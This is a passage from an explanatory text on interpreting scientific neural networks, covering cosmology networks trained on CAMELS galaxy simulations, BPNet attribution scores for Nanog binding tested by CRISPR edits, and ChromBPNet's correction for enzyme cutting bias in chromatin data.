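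Saliency maps and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, failed to identify the most important properties, probably because many properties are strongly correlated. The researchers instead left out each property in turn, retrained the model, discarded the property that mattered least and repeated the process. They used decision trees because neural networks would have taken too long. The two most important properties in both codes were the galaxy's stellar mass and its maximum circular velocity, the highest speed at which matter would orbit in it. Stellar metallicity, the proportion of heavy elements in the galaxy's stars, also ranked high. A neural network limited to the best five IllustrisTNG properties found this way had an error 27 per cent larger than one using all 17. With the five properties that SHAP ranked highest, the error was 47 per cent larger.

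The physical explanation was that a universe with more matter puts more dark matter into each galaxy, which deepens the galaxy's gravitational well and raises orbital speeds. Several tests supported it:

- In the simulations, galaxies with the same stellar mass had higher maximum velocities when Ωₘ was higher, and also when they contained more dark matter.
- Removing the five properties most affected by dark matter nearly doubled the network's error.
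- Removing maximum velocity from the best five properties left the network unable to estimate Ωₘ.

The researchers acknowledge that the explanation is incomplete. A network given only velocity, stellar mass and the true feedback settings had an error 91 per cent larger than the full network's, so the full network needed more than the relation between velocity and stellar mass to reach its accuracy.

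The design of the simulations may also have shaped the explanation. Every original simulation used the same density of ordinary matter, Ω_b. When the team ran six more simulations with different values of Ω_b, velocity at a given stellar mass followed the ratio Ωₘ/Ω_b more closely than Ωₘ itself. The network may have been measuring this ratio, which looked like Ωₘ only because Ω_b never changed. The team also considered whether the network had relied on a numerical artefact. For example, the mass of each simulated dark matter particle depends directly on Ωₘ, a dependence with no counterpart in nature. They thought this unlikely but could not rule it out.

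### Galaxies from other codes

When Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues tested the IllustrisTNG network on SIMBA galaxies, it usually gave the wrong density, and the SIMBA network failed on IllustrisTNG galaxies. Using only velocity, stellar mass and metallicity didn't help. Velocity rises with Ωₘ in both codes, as the physical explanation predicts, but the two codes produce galaxies with different combinations of properties. A network that has learned the exact relation in one code can therefore be badly wrong in the other. The researchers warned that their method was not ready for real galaxies.

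In *Cosmology with one galaxy?*, Echeverri, Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues (2023) repeated the study with a third code, ASTRID. They again reached a precision of about 10 per cent, with velocity, stellar mass and metallicity among the most important properties. They then took networks trained on each of the three codes and tested them on all three and on a fourth, Magneticum. The same properties had been among the most important for all three codes, but none of the networks had learned a relation that held reliably across codes.

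Much of the failure came from a minority of galaxies. For each galaxy the researchers computed

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(\Omega_{\text{true}} - \Omega_{\text{predicted}})^2}{\sigma^2}$$

where σ is the network's own error bar. Removing galaxies with a χ² above 7, whose estimates were off by more than about 2.6 error bars, greatly improved the results. For the ASTRID network, this meant removing 11 per cent of IllustrisTNG galaxies, 26 per cent of SIMBA galaxies and 30 per cent of Magneticum galaxies. But computing χ² requires the true density, so nobody can use this filter on the sky. Echeverri and colleagues suggest excluding galaxies unlike those in the training data instead, since the worst failures tended to be of that kind. Even with the filter, the ASTRID network failed on Magneticum galaxies when Ωₘ was above about 0.3.

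They also tried training on two codes at once, a remedy the 2022 study had proposed. The resulting networks worked on both training codes but failed on a third. This might happen if a network recognises which code produced a galaxy and applies a separate rule for each code.

In *On the effects of parameters on galaxy properties in CAMELS*, Contardo, Trotta and colleagues (2025) compared IllustrisTNG and ASTRID simulations with identical settings. A simple classifier using four galaxy properties could tell which code a galaxy came from about 85 per cent of the time. The team also explained that Ωₘ is easy to estimate within one code because changing it shifts galaxy properties strongly, while most other settings have little effect. The exception is the energy of winds driven by exploding stars, which can imitate a change in Ωₘ unless metallicity is taken into account. The network's success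 thus depends partly on which processes the programmers allowed to vary. If real galaxies vary in some other way that imitates Ωₘ, tests inside these simulations cannot reveal it.

### What happened with real galaxies

Busillo, Tortora and colleagues (2023), in *CASCO*, compared CAMELS simulations with 152 real galaxies. Instead of training a network, they looked for the simulations that best reproduced how the galaxies' size, dark matter and total mass vary with stellar mass. They first tried the procedure on simulated galaxies, and it recovered the correct settings every time. The real galaxies then gave three different answers:

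| Code used for the comparison | Estimate of Ωₘ |
|---|---|
| IllustrisTNG | 0.27 |
| SIMBA | 0.14 |
| ASTRID | 0.44 |

The galaxies were the same each time, so at most one of these values can be right. An explanation based on SIMBA could accurately describe both how a network estimates Ωₘ and how SIMBA galaxies depend on it, but still give the wrong relation for real galaxies.

Busillo and colleagues favour IllustrisTNG because it had the best overall fit to the galaxies and its density estimate agrees with measurements from the cosmic microwave background. SIMBA's estimate does not agree with those measurements, and the best ASTRID simulations have an unrealistic distribution of galaxy masses. These are reasonable grounds for trusting one simulator more than another, but anyone who chooses a simulator because it gives the accepted density can no longer use the result as an independent measurement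 of that density.

### Looking for features that all the codes share

The 2022 study proposed two further remedies. One was contrastive learning, which here means training that pushes a network to use only features common to different simulators. Contardo and colleagues object that this helps with real data only under two strong assumptions, that reality lies within or near the range of the simulations and that all the simulators are about equally close to the truth. Features shared by several simulators may also reflect shared mistakes.

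The other proposal was to find a formula and calibrate it on real data. Liao, Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Cosmology with one galaxy*, took up the first half of this. They used symbolic regression, which searches combinations of simple mathematical operations for a short formula that fits the data. From IllustrisTNG galaxies they obtained

$$\Omega_m = \ln\!\left[\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}} + c\right] - \frac{a}{R}, \qquad x = \frac{Z_\star}{M_\star}\cdot\frac{\Omega_b^2\,V^3}{k\,G\,H_0}$$

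Here Z⋆ is stellar metallicity, M⋆ is stellar mass, V is a typical speed within the galaxy, and R compares the spatial extent of its stars with that of all its matter. G is the gravitational constant and H₀ is the expansion rate of the universe. The team fitted k, c and a separately for each code.

The formula accounts for 77 per cent of the variation in Ωₘ among IllustrisTNG galaxies and 73 per cent in ASTRID, but does less well in SIMBA and a fourth code, SWIFT-EAGLE. Liao and colleagues interpret x as a measure of how well a galaxy holds on to its gas and heavy elements, which depends on the depth of its gravitational well. They argue that the formula reflects a real physical connection because the same structure works in all four codes.

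That is better evidence than success in one code, but the fitted numbers differ considerably. The value of k is 5.68 for IllustrisTNG and 14.88 for SIMBA. Without the small a/R term, a galaxy that gives an Ωₘ of 0.30 with the IllustrisTNG numbers gives 0.19 with SIMBA's. The a/R term also changes sign in SIMBA. In IllustrisTNG simulations that varied 28 parameters, including Ω_b and H₀, the search returned a related formula with a different correction term, and that formula's estimates of Ωₘ levelled off near 0.43 however high the true value was.

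The team has not yet tested the formula on real galaxies. In the simulations, they could fit k, c and a because they had galaxies from many universes with different, known densities. Real galaxies all come from one universe with one density, so fitting k, c and a to them would require taking Ωₘ from another measurement. The formula could then no longer provide an independent estimate of Ωₘ.

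## Nanog binding to DNA: from attribution scores to edited cells

Biologists can test an explanation by editing living cells. Avsec, Weilert and colleagues did this in *Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax* (2021), which studied Nanog, a protein that helps mouse embryonic stem cells stay unspecialised. They trained a network called BPNet to predict where Nanog and three other proteins bind to DNA, used attribution scores to find the patterns the network relied on, and then edited two of those patterns in cells. The edits confirmed one of their two main claims about Nanog at one place in the genome, but did not test the other.

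### Motifs and the dispute over spacing

DNA is a double helix that carries a sequence of bases, each of which is A, C, G or T. Biologists measure its length in base pairs (bp), and the helix makes a full turn about every 10.5 bp. Transcription factors are proteins that attach to DNA and help switch genes on or off. Each recognises a particular short sequence, called its motif. In stretches of DNA called enhancers, several transcription factors bind near one another and together raise the activity of a gene.

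A motif does not guarantee binding, since the genome contains far more copies of most motifs than the proteins occupy. Neighbouring motifs also affect binding, but biologists disagree about whether the distance between them matters. In the enhanceosome model, motifs must sit at fixed distances so that the proteins fit together, while the billboard model allows almost any arrangement. Avsec and colleagues describe experiments altering individual enhancers that support spacing rules, but also searches of whole genomes that have rarely found spacings more common than chance would predict. Reporter assays that test many DNA sequences at once, by attaching each to a gene whose activity is easy to measure, have given conflicting results too, as Dalal, McAnany and colleagues (2025) note in *Interpreting regulatory mechanisms of Hippo signaling through a deep learning sequence model*.

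### Predicting binding base by base

Avsec and colleagues measured binding with ChIP-nexus. In this method, researchers fix proteins to the DNA, break the DNA into fragments and pull out those attached to one chosen protein. An enzyme then trims each fragment until the protein blocks it, so the point where trimming stops shows the protein's position almost to the base. The team did this for Oct4, Sox2, Nanog and Klf4 in mouse embryonic stem cells and found 147,974 regions, each 1,000 bp long, where at least one of the four bound.

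BPNet's main input is the DNA sequence of a region. Its first layer scans the sequence with filters 25 bp wide, and nine further layers combine information over longer and longer distances. For each protein, the network predicts the total number of trimmed fragments in the region and how they are distributed over the individual bases.

On chromosomes left out of training, the predicted positions of strong binding matched the measurements about as well as repeated experiments matched each other. The predicted totals were less accurate: their rank correlation with the measured totals was 0.62, compared with 0.94 between repeated experiments. The researchers had expected this because the total may also depend on more distant DNA and on how tightly the cell has packed the region. They therefore based their interpretation on the predicted distribution.

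### From scores to motifs

They scored each base with DeepLIFT, a method that starts from the network's output and works back through its layers. Like integrated gradients, it measures contributions against a baseline and has the completeness property. Because BPNet has an output for every position, the researchers combined the scores for all positions into one score per base:

$$c_i = \sum_j p_j\, c_{i \to j}$$

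Here cᵢ→ⱼ is the contribution of base i to the output at position j, and pⱼ is the predicted share of fragments at position j. Positions with strong predicted binding therefore get more weight.

The baseline was a sequence of zeros, which represents no base at any position and matches no real DNA. The researchers chose it because the scores it produced agreed best with how the network's prediction changed when they changed bases in the input. This is a sensible way to choose a baseline, but it supports only the claim that the scores are faithful to the network.

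A thousand scores for each of 147,974 regions are too many to read, so the researchers used the program TF-MoDISco to find short stretches with high scores, group similar ones and average the scores within each group. It found 51 patterns. Eighteen were unusually long, and most of these came from retrotransposons, stretches of DNA that have copied themselves around the genome. A conventional motif description, which counts how often each base occurs, showed long runs of nearly identical DNA because the copies share an ancestor. The averaged scores were high only in the shorter parts that affected predicted binding.

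The team selected 11 representative motifs by hand from the other 33 patterns. Two belonged to Zic3 and Esrrb, proteins whose binding the team had not measured. In new ChIP-nexus experiments, Zic3 bound strongly at its predicted motifs, while Esrrb bound more diffusely. BPNet had not been trained on data for either protein, so these experiments were an independent check on the motifs.

### Experiments on the trained model

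To study spacing, the researchers experimented on the network instead of on cells. They put motif A in the centre of 128 random DNA sequences, added motif B at a chosen distance of up to 160 bp, and averaged the predicted height of the binding peak at A. They measured the effect of B on A as

$$\frac{h_{AB} - (h_B - h_\varnothing)}{h_A}$$

where the subscripts show which motifs were present. The bracket removes any signal that B produces at A's position on its own, and a result of 1 means no effect. Suppose the heights are 18 with both motifs, 10 with A alone, 3 with B alone and 1 with neither. The result is 1.6, so B raises binding at A by 60 per cent.

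Random sequences isolate the two motifs from the rest of the genome, but they differ from the bound regions on which BPNet was trained. Avsec and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with real sequences, replacing one of two existing motifs with random bases. The effects were weaker but depended on distance in much the same way. In *Cooperativity enables widespread role of low-affinity motifs in chromatin accessibility*, a later study from the same laboratory, Weilert, Brennan and colleagues (2026) warn that predictions may become unreliable when researchers alter several motifs at once.

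One of the experiments' two main findings about Nanog was that a Sox2 motif raised predicted Nanog binding nearby, but a Nanog motif did not raise predicted Sox2 binding.

The network also predicted that Nanog binding would rise and fall with the distance to a neighbouring Nanog or Sox2 motif, most strongly when the motifs were less than 35 bp apart. The attribution scores around Nanog motifs rose and fell too, with a period of 10.5 ± 0.3 bp. This is one turn of the DNA helix, so motifs separated by a whole number of turns face the same way. The network predicted this pattern only for Nanog, and nobody had designed it to look for one. The researchers call such preferences "soft" syntax because the proteins can bind at many spacings but bind better at some.

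### How the researchers checked the findings

A regular pattern in the scores could come from the measuring process, an accident of training or the history of the genome. The researchers guarded against the first of these with a control experiment that measured background signal, which they gave to the network as an additional input:

$$\text{prediction} = f_{\text{model}}(\text{sequence}) + f_{\text{control}}(\text{control signal})$$

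The second term is zero wherever the control signal is zero. During training, it can account for the background, so the first term can capture what the DNA sequence adds. This corrects only biases that appear in the control experiment. Later models such as ChromBPNet (Pampari, Shcherbina and colleagues, 2025) also correct for the sequence preferences of the enzymes used in an experiment.

Next, the team trained five models on different subsets of the regions. The motifs, the effects of distance and the periodicity appeared in all five, so they are unlikely to be accidents of training. But the models all used the same architecture and data from the same experiments, and a flaw in either could have affected all five.

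Retrotransposons, stretches of DNA that copy themselves to new places in the genome, posed a different problem. When one contains two motifs, its copies preserve the distance between them, so that distance can become common throughout the genome without having any effect on binding. Of the most frequent 1 per cent of distances between motif pairs, 83 per cent came from one broad class of retrotransposons. The team excluded retrotransposons when testing pairs of motifs in real sequences and when counting which pairs occur close together. Recognising this problem required knowledge of how genomes evolve, much as recognising the markers on the chest X-rays required knowledge of radiology.

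The researchers then plotted the measured Nanog signal against the distance between motifs for thousands of motif pairs, including 8,930 data points for pairs of Nanog motifs. The signal rose and fell with the same period, so the pattern is present in the binding data and is not an artifact of the network. Models trained on data from ChIP-seq, an older and less precise method that omits the trimming step, also recovered the periodicity.

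The distances between Nanog motifs in the genome were also periodic, but this is weaker evidence because the team located the motifs using BPNet's scores, which depend partly on neighbouring motifs. If the network gives higher scores to motifs at certain spacings, the motifs found this way will tend to have those spacings. Conventional motif searches did not find the periodicity. Avsec and colleagues say this is because those searches ignore the surrounding sequence, but selecting motifs by BPNet's scores could explain part of the difference. The measured signal is less open to this objection because its strength comes from the experiment, although the team still used the network's scores to select which motifs to include.

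### What the cell edits tested

Finally, the researchers used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to change two bases in a Sox2 motif in one group of cells and two bases in a nearby Nanog motif in another. For each edit they grew three separate cell lines, each from a single edited cell, and measured binding in all of them. Repeating the edit in this way makes it unlikely that an unnoticed change in one cell caused the result. The results matched BPNet's predictions:

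| Edited motif | Sox2 binding | Nanog binding |
|---|---|---|
| Sox2 | Lost at the edited motif | Almost lost near the edit, reduced at the Nanog motif |
| Nanog | No noticeable change | Lost at the edited motif, reduced nearby |

Unlike the attribution scores, the edits provide evidence of cause and effect. If Sox2 and Nanog tended to bind in the same places only because both respond to some third factor, damaging the Sox2 motif should not have reduced Nanog binding. At this site, then, the Sox2 motif helps Nanog bind, and Sox2 binds without help from the Nanog motif.

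This is only one site, and the researchers chose it because it had both motifs and periodic Nanog binding. Later work from the same laboratory shows why the number of sites matters. In *Positional interpretation of cis-regulatory code and nucleosome organization with deep learning models*, McAnany, Weilert and colleagues (2026) used a related network to design three changes to yeast DNA, each meant to alter how the DNA is packed. When tested in yeast, two worked as predicted and the third did not.

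The two edited motifs are about 122 bp apart, judging by their published coordinates. BPNet predicted the strongest interaction at distances below 35 bp, so the Sox2 edit tested a longer-range effect.

The edits didn't test the periodicity either, because they disabled motifs without changing the distance between them. Nanog binding should fall after either edit whether or not it depends on the turn of the helix. The evidence for a 10.5 bp preference therefore consists of the attribution scores, the experiments on the network and the pattern in the binding data.

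A direct test would be to insert extra bases between two motifs that are close together. Inserting d base pairs turns one motif relative to the other by an angle of

$$\theta = 360^\circ \times \frac{d}{10.5}$$

Inserting five base pairs between two binding sites turns one relative to the other by about 171 degrees, almost to the opposite side of the helix. Inserting ten or eleven brings it back to within about 17 degrees of its original direction. If the direction matters, Nanog binding should drop after an insertion of five and largely recover after an insertion of ten or eleven. If only distance matters, the longer insertion should reduce binding at least as much as the shorter one.

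### Two possible causes of the periodicity

Even a successful insertion experiment would leave the physical cause uncertain. One of two explanations Avsec and colleagues suggest is that proteins on the same side of the helix can touch and stabilize each other, as the lambda repressor from a virus and the lac repressor from a bacterium are known to do. Nanog and Sox2 do bind to each other. *A direct physical interaction between Nanog and Sox2* (2013) reports that cells with a version of Sox2 that binds Nanog poorly formed half as many undifferentiated colonies as cells with normal Sox2. This suggests that the contact matters to stem cells, but not that it determines the spacing of motifs.

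The other possibility is that Nanog binds to DNA while it is wrapped around nucleosomes, spools of protein that each hold about 150 bp. Each side of the helix faces outwards once per turn, so the motifs Nanog can reach from the outside would be about 10.5 bp apart even if the bound proteins never touch. *Transcriptome profiles and chromatin states in mouse androgenetic haploid embryonic stem cells* (2023) found Nanog's binding sites mainly between nucleosomes. This is some evidence against the explanation, but a nucleosome map shows where nucleosomes usually are, so it cannot rule out that Nanog first bound while the DNA was still wrapped.

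BPNet cannot distinguish the two causes, because both would produce the same relation between sequence and binding in its training data. Researchers could repeat the binding measurements in cells with Sox2 altered to bind Nanog poorly. If contact between the two proteins is responsible, the periodic pattern around Sox2 motifs should weaken. If Nanog binds to the outside of nucleosomes, the pattern should persist wherever the altered Sox2 still opens the DNA normally.

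### Why Sox2 helps Nanog

Later experiments may explain why the help goes only one way. Some transcription factors, called pioneer factors, can bind to wrapped DNA and clear nucleosomes away, which makes the DNA accessible to other proteins. Maresca, van den Brand and colleagues (2023), in *Pioneer activity distinguishes activating from non‐activating SOX2 binding sites*, used a chemical to rapidly destroy one chosen protein in stem cells. Within two hours of losing Sox2, the cells had lost accessibility at 6,365 regions, while destroying Nanog changed accessibility at hardly any. The experiment measured accessibility rather than binding, but it fits the idea that Sox2 opens DNA that Nanog then binds.

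Weilert and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by training one network to predict accessibility and another to predict binding. Both learned the Sox2 and Klf4 motifs and the combined Oct4-Sox2 motif, but only the binding network learned the Nanog motif. The researchers also edited the enhancer from the 2021 study, changing the same Sox2 motif, a weak Oct4-Sox2 motif about 30 bp away, or both, and measured accessibility. The two motifs together increased accessibility by more than the sum of their separate effects.

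At another enhancer, the researchers edited two identical Sox2 motifs one at a time. Disabling the one closer to other pioneer motifs cut accessibility more than threefold, and Sox2 also stopped binding to the intact motif further away. Disabling the more distant motif only slightly affected accessibility, and Sox2 still bound to the closer one. So one-way help can occur even between two copies of the same motif, and here it depended on their surroundings. The measured changes in accessibility differed slightly from the network's predictions. They used only one cell line per edit, which gives less protection against unnoticed changes elsewhere in the genome.

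McAnany and colleagues trained a new network on the 2021 binding data and calculated separate attribution scores for each position in the output. Nanog motifs affected predicted Nanog binding only nearby, whereas Oct4-Sox2 motifs affected it over a broad stretch. This pattern would be expected if Oct4 and Sox2 open the DNA and Nanog does not, but it is not independent confirmation because the data were the same.

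Experiments that remove Oct4 suggest that Nanog binding depends less on Oct4 itself than on whether the DNA is open. *The pioneer factor OCT4 requires the chromatin remodeller BRG1* (2017) found that Sox2 and Nanog binding fell most where accessibility fell most. Yet *Auxin-degron system identifies immediate mechanisms of OCT4* (2021) found Nanog still bound 90 minutes after researchers triggered Oct4's rapid destruction. *Oct4 differentially regulates chromatin opening and enhancer transcription in pluripotent stem cells* (2022) compared binding before and 24 hours after the start of Oct4 removal, and found that Nanog had left the enhancers that depended on Oct4 but had increased at others.

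Nanog may still help Sox2 bind at some regions. In *The molecular logic of Nanog-induced self-renewal in mouse embryonic stem cells* (2019), Heurtier, Owens and colleagues shut off Nanog production for 24 hours. Binding by other factors, including Sox2, dropped sharply at more than 6,000 regions, and the DNA there became less accessible. Sox2 binding increased at some other regions. Losing Nanog changes the activity of other genes, and a day is long enough for such indirect effects, which may be why the result differs from that of Maresca and colleagues. Removing a protein from the whole cell is also a different test from disabling one motif. Even with these caveats, the 2021 edit cannot support a general rule that Sox2 binds independently of Nanog.

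### Changing the distance between motifs

Dalal and colleagues did change the spacing, but for two other proteins, TEAD4 and TFAP2C, in mouse stem cells that give rise to the placenta. They had trained BPNet on binding data from these cells, and it predicted that a TFAP2C motif would strengthen TEAD4 binding more when the two were closer together. To test this, they disabled the TEAD4 motif in each of three enhancers and added an identical one at a different distance from the TFAP2C motif. In reporter assays, moving the motifs apart lowered the activity of one enhancer, and moving them closer together raised the activity of the other two.

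The researchers then edited the genome of living cells to increase the distance at the first of these enhancers from 20 to 60 bp. TEAD4 binding and two markers of enhancer activity fell there, while other enhancers stayed the same. This is much more direct evidence for a spacing effect than the 2021 edits, and it shows that BPNet can identify a distance preference that holds in cells. But this preference is for shorter distances, not for whole turns of the helix. Moving a motif by 40 bp changes both its distance and the direction it faces, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Nanog's periodicity still needs to be tested with an experiment that can separate them.

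## Chromatin data: attributions that described an enzyme

BPNet, the network in the Nanog study, predicts where a protein binds. Biologists have adapted its design to predict which stretches of DNA are open, or accessible. They measure openness with enzymes, and every enzyme cuts some DNA sequences more readily than others. A network can therefore predict the measurements well partly by learning which sequences the enzyme cuts more readily. Its attribution scores will then be high for some bases that affect where the enzyme cuts but have no role in the cell.

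### How enzymes measure open DNA

Two common methods, ATAC-seq and DNase-seq, rely on enzymes that cut mostly where DNA is open. ATAC-seq uses Tn5, which cuts DNA and attaches short tags to the ends, and DNase-seq uses DNase I, which only cuts. Researchers count the cuts at each base. A region with many cuts is open, and a small gap in the cuts, called a footprint, can mark a place where a bound protein shields the DNA. MNase-seq maps nucleosomes by digesting exposed DNA with the enzyme MNase and sequencing the fragments that nucleosomes protected.

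Biologists have long known about these preferences. The first ATAC-seq paper already described Tn5's, according to *Correction of transposase sequence bias in ATAC-seq data with rule ensemble modeling*. To a good approximation, the share of cuts at a base is proportional to its openness multiplied by the enzyme's preference for the sequence there. Suppose a protein covers the third of four positions:

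| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Enzyme's preference | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Share of observed cuts | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

The covered position gets twice as many cuts as positions 1 and 4, so the footprint disappears. A network that predicts the bottom row perfectly must have learned the enzyme's preference as well as the openness. Dividing the bottom row by the middle one would recover the footprint, but in a real experiment researchers observe only the bottom row.

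### Tn5 in the attribution scores

Pampari and colleagues trained an enlarged version of BPNet on ATAC-seq and DNase-seq data from K562, a line of human leukaemia cells. Like the original, it predicted a total for each region and how that total was distributed over the bases, but the total was now the number of cuts. On chromosomes left out of training, the predicted distributions were nearly as close to the measurements as the noise in the data allowed. The correlation between predicted and measured totals was about 0.7.

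The researchers then calculated DeepLIFT scores separately for the two outputs. The scores for the total were high at the motifs of well-known transcription factors. The scores for the distribution were weaker at several of those motifs and high at other bases that matched no known motif. When they grouped high-scoring stretches from 30,000 regions, the most prominent of the unfamiliar patterns closely resembled the sequence preference of Tn5. In the DNase-seq network, one pattern matched the sequence preference of DNase I, but it was less common and had less influence.

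These scores were faithful to the network and reflected a real effect, since Tn5 does cut more often at such sequences. Like an explanation that describes a simulator, they described part of the process that produced the data. They would have become a confabulated mechanism only if a biologist had mistaken the patterns for motifs that control how cells open their DNA.

Pampari and colleagues could identify the patterns because they already knew which DNA sequences Tn5 prefers. Someone without that knowledge might have announced the motif of an undiscovered transcription factor. But there were other warning signs, because the scores for the two outputs disagreed and the unfamiliar patterns changed with the enzyme used, even in cells of the same type.

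### Training one network on the enzyme and another on the rest

Pampari and colleagues built ChromBPNet from two networks to separate the enzyme's effect from the biology. They trained the smaller one, the bias model, on background regions, where DNA is mostly closed and few transcription factors bind, so the pattern of cuts should mainly reflect the enzyme. The bias model can use only about 100 bp of sequence around each position, which is enough to capture the enzyme's sequence preference but too little to capture most long-range effects.

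They then froze the bias model, so that further training could not change its parameters, and scaled its output to fit the open regions. Finally, they trained the larger network to account for whatever the bias model had not explained. If b is the output of the bias model and r that of the larger network, the predicted share of cuts at position j is

$$P_j = \frac{e^{\,b_j + r_j}}{\sum_k e^{\,b_k + r_k}}$$

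Adding b and r in the exponent has the same effect as multiplying preference by openness in the table. To get a corrected prediction, the researchers leave out b. They calculate attribution scores from the larger network alone.

In GM12878, a human immune cell line, the correction removed the Tn5 patterns from the scores and left the motifs of transcription factors known to be important in these cells. The team also ran a negative control with GATA1, a transcription factor that these cells don't produce. The uncorrected network still predicted a footprint at GATA1 motifs. This footprint was identical to the one the bias model predicted, so it came from the Tn5 enzyme. The corrected network predicted no footprint. A biologist relying on the uncorrected network could have wrongly reported that GATA1 was bound in these cells.

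The researchers also tested the correction by comparing ATAC-seq and DNase-seq, which use different enzymes. If the correction works, networks trained separately on the two kinds of data from the same cells should agree more closely after it is applied. In K562 cells, the Jensen-Shannon distance between the two profiles was 0.81 for the measured data, 0.58 for the uncorrected predictions and 0.26 for the corrected predictions. The first drop probably comes from smoothing out random noise, so only the second is evidence for the correction. This test would miss any distortion that the two methods share.

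A more obvious control, measuring the enzyme's preference on naked DNA (DNA stripped of proteins), worked less well. When Pampari and colleagues trained a bias model on such data, it corrected the profiles incompletely and left spurious patterns rich in G and C. Tn5 apparently behaves differently on DNA that is packed with proteins.

### How the correction can remove real motifs

Some background regions are slightly open, and transcription factors bind there. If the bias model is trained on too many of these regions, it learns transcription factor motifs along with the enzyme's preference. ChromBPNet then subtracts these motifs as bias, so the final explanation omits part of the biology.

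To prevent this, the researchers use only background regions with few cuts. They keep a region if its total number of cuts N satisfies

$$N < f \times q_{0.01}$$

where q₀.₀₁ is the total that 99 per cent of open regions exceed, and f is a fraction that the user chooses. If q₀.₀₁ is 200 and f is 0.5, only regions with fewer than 100 cuts remain. The researchers train a bias model, calculate its attribution scores and look for motifs of transcription factors. If they find any, they lower f and train again.

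The software's documentation requires a bias model to pass this check before users continue. The *Bias model training and quality check report* tells users to discard any bias model with an obvious transcription factor motif, because using it would remove the motif's contribution along with the enzyme's. Setting f too low causes a different problem, according to the ChromBPNet project's FAQ. The few regions that remain may contain more A and T than open regions do, and the bias model learns this difference as if it were a property of the enzyme.

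Users also check the corrected network for traces of the enzyme. They insert sequences that Tn5 prefers and measure the largest response in the predicted profile, which should stay below 0.003. In one published *Bias factorized ChromBPNet training and quality check report*, the average was 0.001.

Both checks depend on identifying patterns. Software compares each pattern with a database of known motifs and enzyme preferences, and the user reviews the matches. A familiar motif in the bias model is easy to spot, but a real motif that nobody has catalogued could be mistaken for an enzyme preference. The checks also use a sample of 30,000 regions, so a rare motif might not appear. The procedure therefore protects known biology better than it protects the discoveries scientists might want to make with the network.

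### Why accuracy could not reveal the problem

Researchers normally test such a network on chromosomes held out from training, but the same enzyme cut those chromosomes too, so learning the enzyme's preference improves the test score as well as the training score.

Accuracy cannot show whether the correction has divided the signal properly either. The predicted distribution depends only on the sum b + r. Adding any pattern h to the bias term and subtracting it from the other term changes nothing:

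$$(b_j + h_j) + (r_j - h_j) = b_j + r_j$$

If h is the effect of a real motif, this change removes the motif from the corrected explanation and leaves every prediction unchanged. The assumption that background regions show the enzyme's effect and little else determines the division, and evidence for that assumption has to come from checks such as the GATA1 control.

Experimental results agree with the algebra. In K562 cells, the full ChromBPNet, with its bias model, was no more accurate than the network without one. Chandra, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Refining sequence-to-activity models by increasing model resolution*, made a broader comparison using bpAI-TAC, a network that predicts ATAC-seq data for 90 types of mouse immune cell. They trained it without correction and with three bias models, two based on naked DNA and one on closed regions. All four versions predicted differences in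 openness between cell types about equally well.

Chandra and colleagues suggest that this happens because the network predicts the total and the distribution separately, so the part that predicts totals can ignore sequences that affect only where the cuts fall. Learning the distribution still raised the average correlation between predicted and measured differences for pairs of cell types from 0.46 to 0.58, so the detailed profiles contain biological information as well as the enzyme's preference.

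However, the footprints from bpAI-TAC were less distinct than ChromBPNet's even after correction. Chandra and colleagues could not tell whether the bias models, the amount of data or the network's design was responsible. Reading footprints or motifs from the distribution requires the correction, but finding which regions are open in which cells probably does not.

Tn5's preference may affect more than the distribution. Pampari and colleagues concluded that it affects only the distribution, because their bias model could not predict the totals in open regions and the scores for the totals contained no Tn5 patterns. But *Comprehensive understanding of Tn5 insertion preference improves transcription regulatory element identification* (2021) suggests that the preference can alter the local signal that software uses to decide which regions are open. Pampari and colleagues started from regions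 that such software had already selected, so their result doesn't rule this out.

### Linking each output position to each base

McAnany and colleagues calculated the separate scores for Nanog binding with a method called pairwise influence by sequence attribution, or PISA. For every pair of positions, PISA gives a score, ℙᵢ→ⱼ, for how much input base i contributed to the output at position j. The scores form a grid in which an enzyme's preference is easy to see. It appears as a narrow band along the diagonal, where i and j are nearly equal, because the enzyme responds only to bases close to the cut. A motif that opens DNA over a long distance appears as a stripe.

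The team tried PISA on ATAC-seq data from fruit fly embryos, using a correction like ChromBPNet's. The uncorrected network showed a strong diagonal band and three faint stripes from motifs of the transcription factor Zelda. The bias model showed only the band, and the corrected network showed only the stripes.

The grid also showed that some repeats of the bases C and A lowered the number of cuts in the middle of a small area and raised it on either side. BPNet's combined scores can hide this effect because the positive and negative contributions cancel out. When the researchers replaced 712 of these repeats in simulated sequences, the predicted dip disappeared, but the total number of cuts hardly changed.

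Tn5 favours CA repeats. McAnany, Weilert and colleagues report in *Supplementary Information for Positional Interpretation of Cis-Regulatory Code and Nucleosome Organization* that the measured cuts spike at repeats found by sequence alone but dip slightly at those the network identified. The same short sequence can therefore reflect both the enzyme's preference and the biology. A researcher who discarded every pattern resembling something Tn5 prefers would also lose the biological effect.

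### Using the two ends of a nucleosome

MNase cuts most readily where A and T are common. ChromBPNet corrects for enzyme bias using data that show the enzyme's preference alone, but such data are hard to get for MNase-seq. McAnany and colleagues instead used the geometry of the nucleosome. Each protected fragment has two ends, 5′ and 3′. A base that helps position the nucleosome should affect both ends equally, since they move together, whereas a base that affects only how well MNase cuts should affect just the nearby end.

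The researchers trained a network on yeast data to predict the two ends separately, calculated a PISA grid for each, shifted one grid by 179 bp to line up the ends and subtracted it from the other. For a base i close to the 5′ end at position j, the enzyme's contribution is

$$B_{i \to j} = \mathbb{P}^{5'}_{i \to j} - \mathbb{P}^{3'}_{i \to j+179}$$

For example, if a base contributes 0.5 to the near end and 0.2 to the far end, the method assigns 0.2 to the nucleosome and 0.3 to MNase. The team kept only differences within 13 bp of the cut and summed the contributions at each position to get a profile of the enzyme's preference. They then trained a bias model on that profile and froze it, as in ChromBPNet.

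The correction lowered the peak in the average contribution of bases near the cut from 0.87 to 0.03. Correction with naked DNA left a peak of 0.23, and seqOutBias, an existing statistical method, left 0.07. This comparison somewhat favours the new method, because that method defines bias by the same nearby contributions that the peak measures. The patterns in the scores are better evidence. None of the 40 patterns in the bias model looked like a biological motif, while those in the corrected network included motifs that biologists already knew to affect nucleosomes.

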